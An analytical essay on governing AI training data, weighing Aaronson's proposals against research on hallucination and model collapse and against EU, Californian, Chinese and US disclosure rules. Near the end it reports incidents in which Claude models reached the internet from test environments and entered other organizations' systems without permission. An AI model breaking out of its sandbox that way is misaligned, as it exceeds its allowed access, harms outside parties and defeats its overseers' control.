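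But internet access is a poor guide to who appears in training data. Many people go online without publishing anything, and developers discard much of what others publish. A Tanzanian who blogs in Swahili counts as connected in the ITU's figures, but Meta would have dropped the blog from the five scrapes it used for the first LLaMA, because it filtered out pages that weren't in English. Genre can also skew a data set. Li points to OpenAI's 2018 book collection, whose many romance novels contain stereotyped language about men and women.

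Developers can deliberately correct some of this. For BLOOM, a model backed by the French government, researchers from 60 countries assembled a very large multilingual data set. But the three goals can conflict. Giving extra weight to encyclopedias may make a data set more accurate but less representative of how most people write. Better coverage of Africa would require more data from Africans, and Aaronson reports that African officials already worry about companies using their citizens' data without informed consent.

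### Would better data stop hallucinations?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Aaronson attributes hallucinations to problematic data sets or to the model's wrong assumptions, and argues that more insight into the data could limit hallucinations. She opens her revision with an Air Canada chatbot that in 2022 gave a grieving customer wrong advice about refunds, but she doesn't trace that mistake to training data.

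Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a model can make such errors even if all its training data is true. They argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, because a model that could do the first could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones. When the training data offers no way to recognize the right answer, a model that answers anyway will make mistakes.

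Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Suppose a data set contains 10,000 sentences giving someone's birthday, all of them correct, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear only once. The share of items seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. Another birthday sentence from the same source would therefore have about a 20 percent chance of being about someone whose birthday was missing from the data. The model could only guess that date, and it would be wrong about 364 times in 365. They conclude that a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

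The estimate assumes that the model gives an answer. The model could avoid the error by responding "I don't know," and later training could teach it to do so. The researchers think common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that responds "I don't know" when uncertain. The researchers suggest telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. At 90 percent confidence, the penalty for a wrong answer would be nine points.

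This weakens Aaronson's premise without refuting it. Kalai and colleagues accept that models also repeat falsehoods from their training data, and cleaning the data would help with those. More data helps with rare facts only if it repeats those facts. A data set made more representative by adding millions of little-known people could contain more facts that appear only once, giving a model more occasions to guess.

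Language models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis looks at the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). It reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

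The figures don't show that Google has the best data. The models differ in training methods as well as in data, and no one has varied one while holding the other fixed. The rate also leaves out the questions a model gets right, where better data would be most likely to show. If two models are each asked 100 questions, one that misses 20 and guesses on 10 of them has a rate of 50 percent, while one that misses 50 and guesses on 10 of them has a rate of 20 percent. Both gave ten false answers, but the first answered 80 questions correctly and the second only 50.

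### Training on the output of other models

Aaronson also warns that as chatbots fill the web with text, developers who scrape it will train new models on the output of old ones. She cites Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that this causes "irreversible defects," and takes this as a sign that scraping could eventually make generative AI useless.

In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each model slightly underrepresents rare material and the next one trains on its output, so rare material disappears first. After enough rounds, the output looks little like the original text. The researchers call this model collapse. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

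Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pursued that point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared what happens when each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data and when it is added to all the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow by the same amount each round without limit. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round level. In their experiments with language models and with models that generate images and molecules, performance declined under replacement but held up under accumulation.

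Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages and archives survive alongside new text. So if developers keep their older data, model collapse is a much weaker argument against scraping than Aaronson suggests. The result doesn't guarantee that models will keep improving or that the added text is true.

It does make human writing from before chatbots more valuable, along with access to what people write now. The older text is still fairly easy to get because Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008. Newer text is increasingly behind logins and contracts that favor companies able to pay. Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that the data sets held by dominant AI companies are becoming a kind of infrastructure. If so, Aaronson's third question, about control by a few companies, may matter more than the other two, because payments to websites can strengthen the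 companies that can afford them.

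## What Aaronson proposes and how far governments have gone

Aaronson proposed her most forceful remedy first, in June 2023, two months before the working paper. She wrote in Barron's, a financial magazine, that Congress should at least consider licensing AI companies that scrape the web. Licensed companies would have to check the consistency, completeness and truthfulness of the data they collect. TRAILS, a research institute where she leads work on data governance, reposted the article as *How to Regulate AI?* Her March 2024 revision of the working paper drops licensing and relies mainly on disclosure and outside audits.

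It is hard to say who would need a license. Meta took most of the text for its first LLaMA model from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit, so a rule for organizations that run crawlers could cover Common Crawl but not Meta. Aaronson complained in the same article that a few large firms may be capturing much of the world's data, but licensing could protect those firms' dominance, since they can easily afford the paperwork and have already done much of their scraping. Congress could answer part of this objection by exempting researchers and small developers, but the large companies would still keep what they had collected.

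### Governing data by objective

In the revision, Aaronson mainly proposes judging training data by objectives such as accuracy and representativeness instead of by type. In *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024), she gives broader evidence that governments usually govern data by type. Her research hub examined 68 countries and the EU from 2019 to 2022. Most protected particular types of data, such as personal data, but were only starting to build the institutions to enforce those protections.

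Some rules already set objectives for the data used in AI. A Canadian directive requires the data in AI systems that the federal government buys to be relevant, accurate, up to date and traceable. Under the EU's AI Act, the data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, should similarly be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Aaronson describes the Act's traceability rules as duties for "high-impact foundation models," but the articles she cites apply to high-risk systems.

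Aaronson doesn't say whom a general chatbot's data should represent. A regulator can ask whether a hiring tool's data reflects job applicants, but a general chatbot serves anyone, on any subject, and counting people, languages or published texts would each give a different answer.

### Records, reports and audits

Documenting where data comes from is the most practical part of Aaronson's program. Her model is the datasheet, which would record a data set's purpose, suitable uses, contents and origins. NIST recommends keeping similar records, including of every later change to the data. Its framework is voluntary, and Aaronson points out that companies can ignore it. Cohen notes that some companies have begun using parts of the datasheet.

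Aaronson would also require companies to report quarterly on the data they acquire, store and analyze, and how they use it. She argues that data is material to a company's health, meaning investors would consider it important. In the Barron's article, she noted that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already makes companies disclose how they handle cyber threats, and she wanted the agency to recommend that a board member and senior managers monitor each company's use of AI.

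This argument does more for investors than for the people in the data. Pirated books are material to investors if they lead to a settlement like Anthropic's $1.5 billion one, but a shortage of Swahili text may never affect the share price.

Under the revision's proposal, outside auditors would check the reports. A developer would give them information on where its data came from and an account of how it tested the data for accuracy, validity and completeness while filtering and using it. The auditors would then verify that this information was complete.

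For the first LLaMA model, they would have received Meta's list of seven sources and records of its filters. They could have compared the list with download logs, stored files and any licenses. But they could have approved the report even if they thought the data was poor, because a company can fully disclose that it discarded non-English web pages.

Aaronson expects more of audits of synthetic data, which she considers opaque because developers own it. Those auditors would check the data itself for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. That is much harder, and they would first need a standard for general chatbots, which her proposal does not define.

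Cohen agrees that disclosure is necessary but thinks it would be "foolhardy" to rely on third-party auditors. She cites the history of financial regulation, including studies of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and of credit rating agencies. In both cases, companies paid the firms that were supposed to check them. The auditors Aaronson proposes would have the same conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them. A regulator could reduce this conflict by appointing the auditors or inspecting the records itself.

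### Which companies would have to report

Aaronson admits that her reporting rules would miss some developers, because corporate governance rules don't cover government entities, privately held firms or public benefit companies. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company were already publicly traded when she wrote, and the gap has narrowed since. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

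Aaronson is also wrong about public benefit companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, but it still had to file a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC before its shares went on sale, because the requirement depends on whether a company sells shares to the public.

OpenAI is the largest American exception. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is also privately held. A rule for anyone who offers a model to the public would apply to both companies, and lawmakers in Europe, California and China have taken that approach.

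### What disclosure laws require

In March 2024 Aaronson wrote that no country required developers to set out the provenance of their data. The EU has since come closest to requiring public disclosure. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks developers to name large public data sets and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers don't have to name individual works in licensed data.

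California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" of the data sets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and how they cleaned it.

The federal AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which members of Congress introduced in December 2023, would have let the Federal Trade Commission decide most of the details of what developers had to tell the commission and the public about their training data. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill.

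China's August 2023 rules for generative AI come closest to what Aaronson means by a systemic approach. They apply to domestic and foreign companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. These companies must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain personal data with consent or on another legal ground. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources, size and types of that data when regulators ask. Aaronson overlooks this requirement when she says that no country had a provenance mandate.

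| Rule | What developers must disclose | Is it provenance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large public data sets, main scraped domains, general descriptions of the rest | Partly |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of data sets and their sources or owners | No, mostly a general description |
| US bill of 2023 | Whatever the Federal Trade Commission decided | Left open; never passed |
| China's 2023 rules | Sources, size and types of data, to regulators on request | Partly, but not for the public |

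If the EU summary named a data set like Books3, a novelist could search that data set for her novels. A blogger whose small site fell outside the top 10 percent would learn nothing from the summary. Both might learn from California's summary only that the training data included copyrighted books and web pages.

Aaronson reports that some analysts found China's rules too vague and too onerous, while others called them impractical. Much of the criticism that they were impractical dates from April 2023 and concerned a draft that would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their data. The final version requires companies only to make an effort, which is easier to comply with but harder to enforce. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends China's method of writing narrow rules and revising them often, arguing that officials gain experience and can reuse what works.

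China's example also shows a risk in governing data by setting goals for it. Someone has to decide what counts as accurate and objective, and the same Chinese rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values." A government could use a data quality standard to remove facts it dislikes. Provenance rules carry less of this risk because they cover where a text came from, not whether it is true.

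### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the drop is due to changes the researchers made to the indicators.

Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, summarized the technical documents of four developers as they stood on 1 January 2026:

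- Google lists web documents, code, images, audio and video.
- OpenAI lists the public internet, third-party partnerships and data that users provide.
- xAI adds data it generates itself to a similar list.
- DeepSeek goes into detail on its model's architecture and training methods, but the summary mentions no data sources.

These disclosures are about as general as Meta's 2023 description of its training data as a "new mix". California's law took effect the same day, so they are better evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily than of what the law achieves.

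DeepSeek's case also complicates Aaronson's advice that users, developers and officials favor models with open data, such as BLOOM and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Aaronson and Moreno note that DeepSeek calls its chatbot open source and has described its training method well enough for others to replicate it. Anyone who follows her advice has to check whether the developer has released or at least documented the data, not just whether it calls the model open source.

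### Objections to disclosure

Developers say that a detailed account of their data would help competitors. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. Cohen, answering companies that object to disclosure on privacy grounds, notes that a law could make them reveal where their data came from and how it is structured without revealing all its contents. This would also protect some trade secrets. A law could also require companies to publish their list of sources but let them disclose each source's share and their filtering methods to a regulator in confidence. Those details are probably worth more to a rival than the fact that a company used Wikipedia.

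Developers can document provenance for each source of training data, though nobody could annotate each of the 1.4 trillion tokens in LLaMA's training data. A crawler has the address of every page it copies, so a developer can save that record automatically. Longpre and colleagues reconstructed years of crawling restrictions for about 14,000 websites from the outside, which is harder than keeping records from the start. Old data sets that changed hands without records would take more work to document. Testing whether data is representative would also take more work, because people must decide what the data should contain.

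Meta named Books3 in its LLaMA paper, authors later sued the company, and its next paper named no sources. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that names its sources takes a legal risk that its secretive competitors avoid, which is a good reason to make disclosure mandatory. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*, that risk is much smaller for a developer that bought its books than for one that downloaded them from a pirate site. Other courts may be less willing to accept training on copyrighted books as fair use, so even careful companies would face some additional claims.

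Confidential audits would ease the trade secret and lawsuit problems, but they would do little for authors and bloggers, who might still not know their work was in the data even if a regulator did. One compromise would be a search service that tells people whether a data set contains their work or website without publishing the whole list. It would be less useful for personal data, because people would have to guess which details to search for.

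### Scraping across borders

Aaronson also wants international rules on scraping. She looks to trade agreements because some already contain binding rules on data that crosses borders, such as the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. She explains in her November 2024 essay that such agreements commit members to letting data flow freely, with exceptions for aims such as privacy and national security. A country could use the privacy exception to argue that a foreign developer was failing to protect its citizens' data.

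About 90 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have been negotiating rules on electronic commerce. In July 2024 they agreed on a "stabilized text." Aaronson reports that it covers personal data but contains no binding commitment to the free flow of data and doesn't mention AI. Adding the text to the WTO's rulebook would require a consensus of all members, including those that stayed out of the talks.

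Aaronson had already written in the revision that she doubted the WTO was the best venue, since its negotiators weren't discussing scraping, generative AI or the quality of data sets. She kept returning to it because she knew of no other international organization with a rules-based system for data. The United States, which had promoted free data flows since 1997, withdrew its support for some provisions in late 2023 to keep room to regulate its own technology companies. China and India also want to keep the same freedom to regulate.

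Trade rules may be the wrong tool. Negotiators designed them to stop governments from blocking data, while Aaronson objects that companies take data too freely. Even a strong agreement wouldn't settle whether a company in one country may scrape a website in another.

Aaronson's goals also conflict over data flows. She warns that barriers to these flows will make it harder to build complete and representative data sets, but many developing countries want to control their own data. She acknowledges this and thinks the talks could still give those countries more influence. They might use it to demand payment or consent before companies collect data from their citizens, which would add to the barriers.

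### Regulating data or regulating models

Recent American policy has focused on what models can do. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An outside auditor would assess whether those controls worked. The companies have since promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and have no deadline for completing the audits, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

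These auditors probably won't do what Aaronson wants. None of the accord's commitments, as Mascellino describes them, mentions training data. An auditor checking biological risks might ask whether a company had removed dangerous material from its data, but could finish the audit without asking where the rest of the data came from.

There is a good case for starting with models. Mascellino connects the accord's wording to a series of incidents, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. A datasheet would have done little to predict this behavior, while testing the model and securing the test environment address it directly. The EU partly follows the same logic by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if the computing power used to train it, a rough measure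 of capability, exceeds a threshold.

Cohen thinks this approach misses the source of many problems. Much of the open web is advertising, propaganda, and posts that platforms encouraged because they attract attention. She argues that models trained on it reproduce those patterns, and that corrections after training often fail because the bias is already in the data. She calls it a "category error" to treat data as just one part of building a model. As a precedent, she suggests environmental law, which removes some chemicals from the supply chain because they are hazardous in any amount.

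Her comparison works best for material that is harmful wherever it appears, such as images of child abuse. It is less convincing for conspiracy theories, because a model may need to have seen one to recognize and rebut it. The extent to which later training can repair a model's faults is an empirical question and may differ from one fault to another.

The choice is easier for copyright and privacy, because the wrong, if there is one, can occur when a company copies a book or collects someone's personal details, before the model produces any output. For example, testing Claude's capabilities would not have uncovered Anthropic's library of pirated books.
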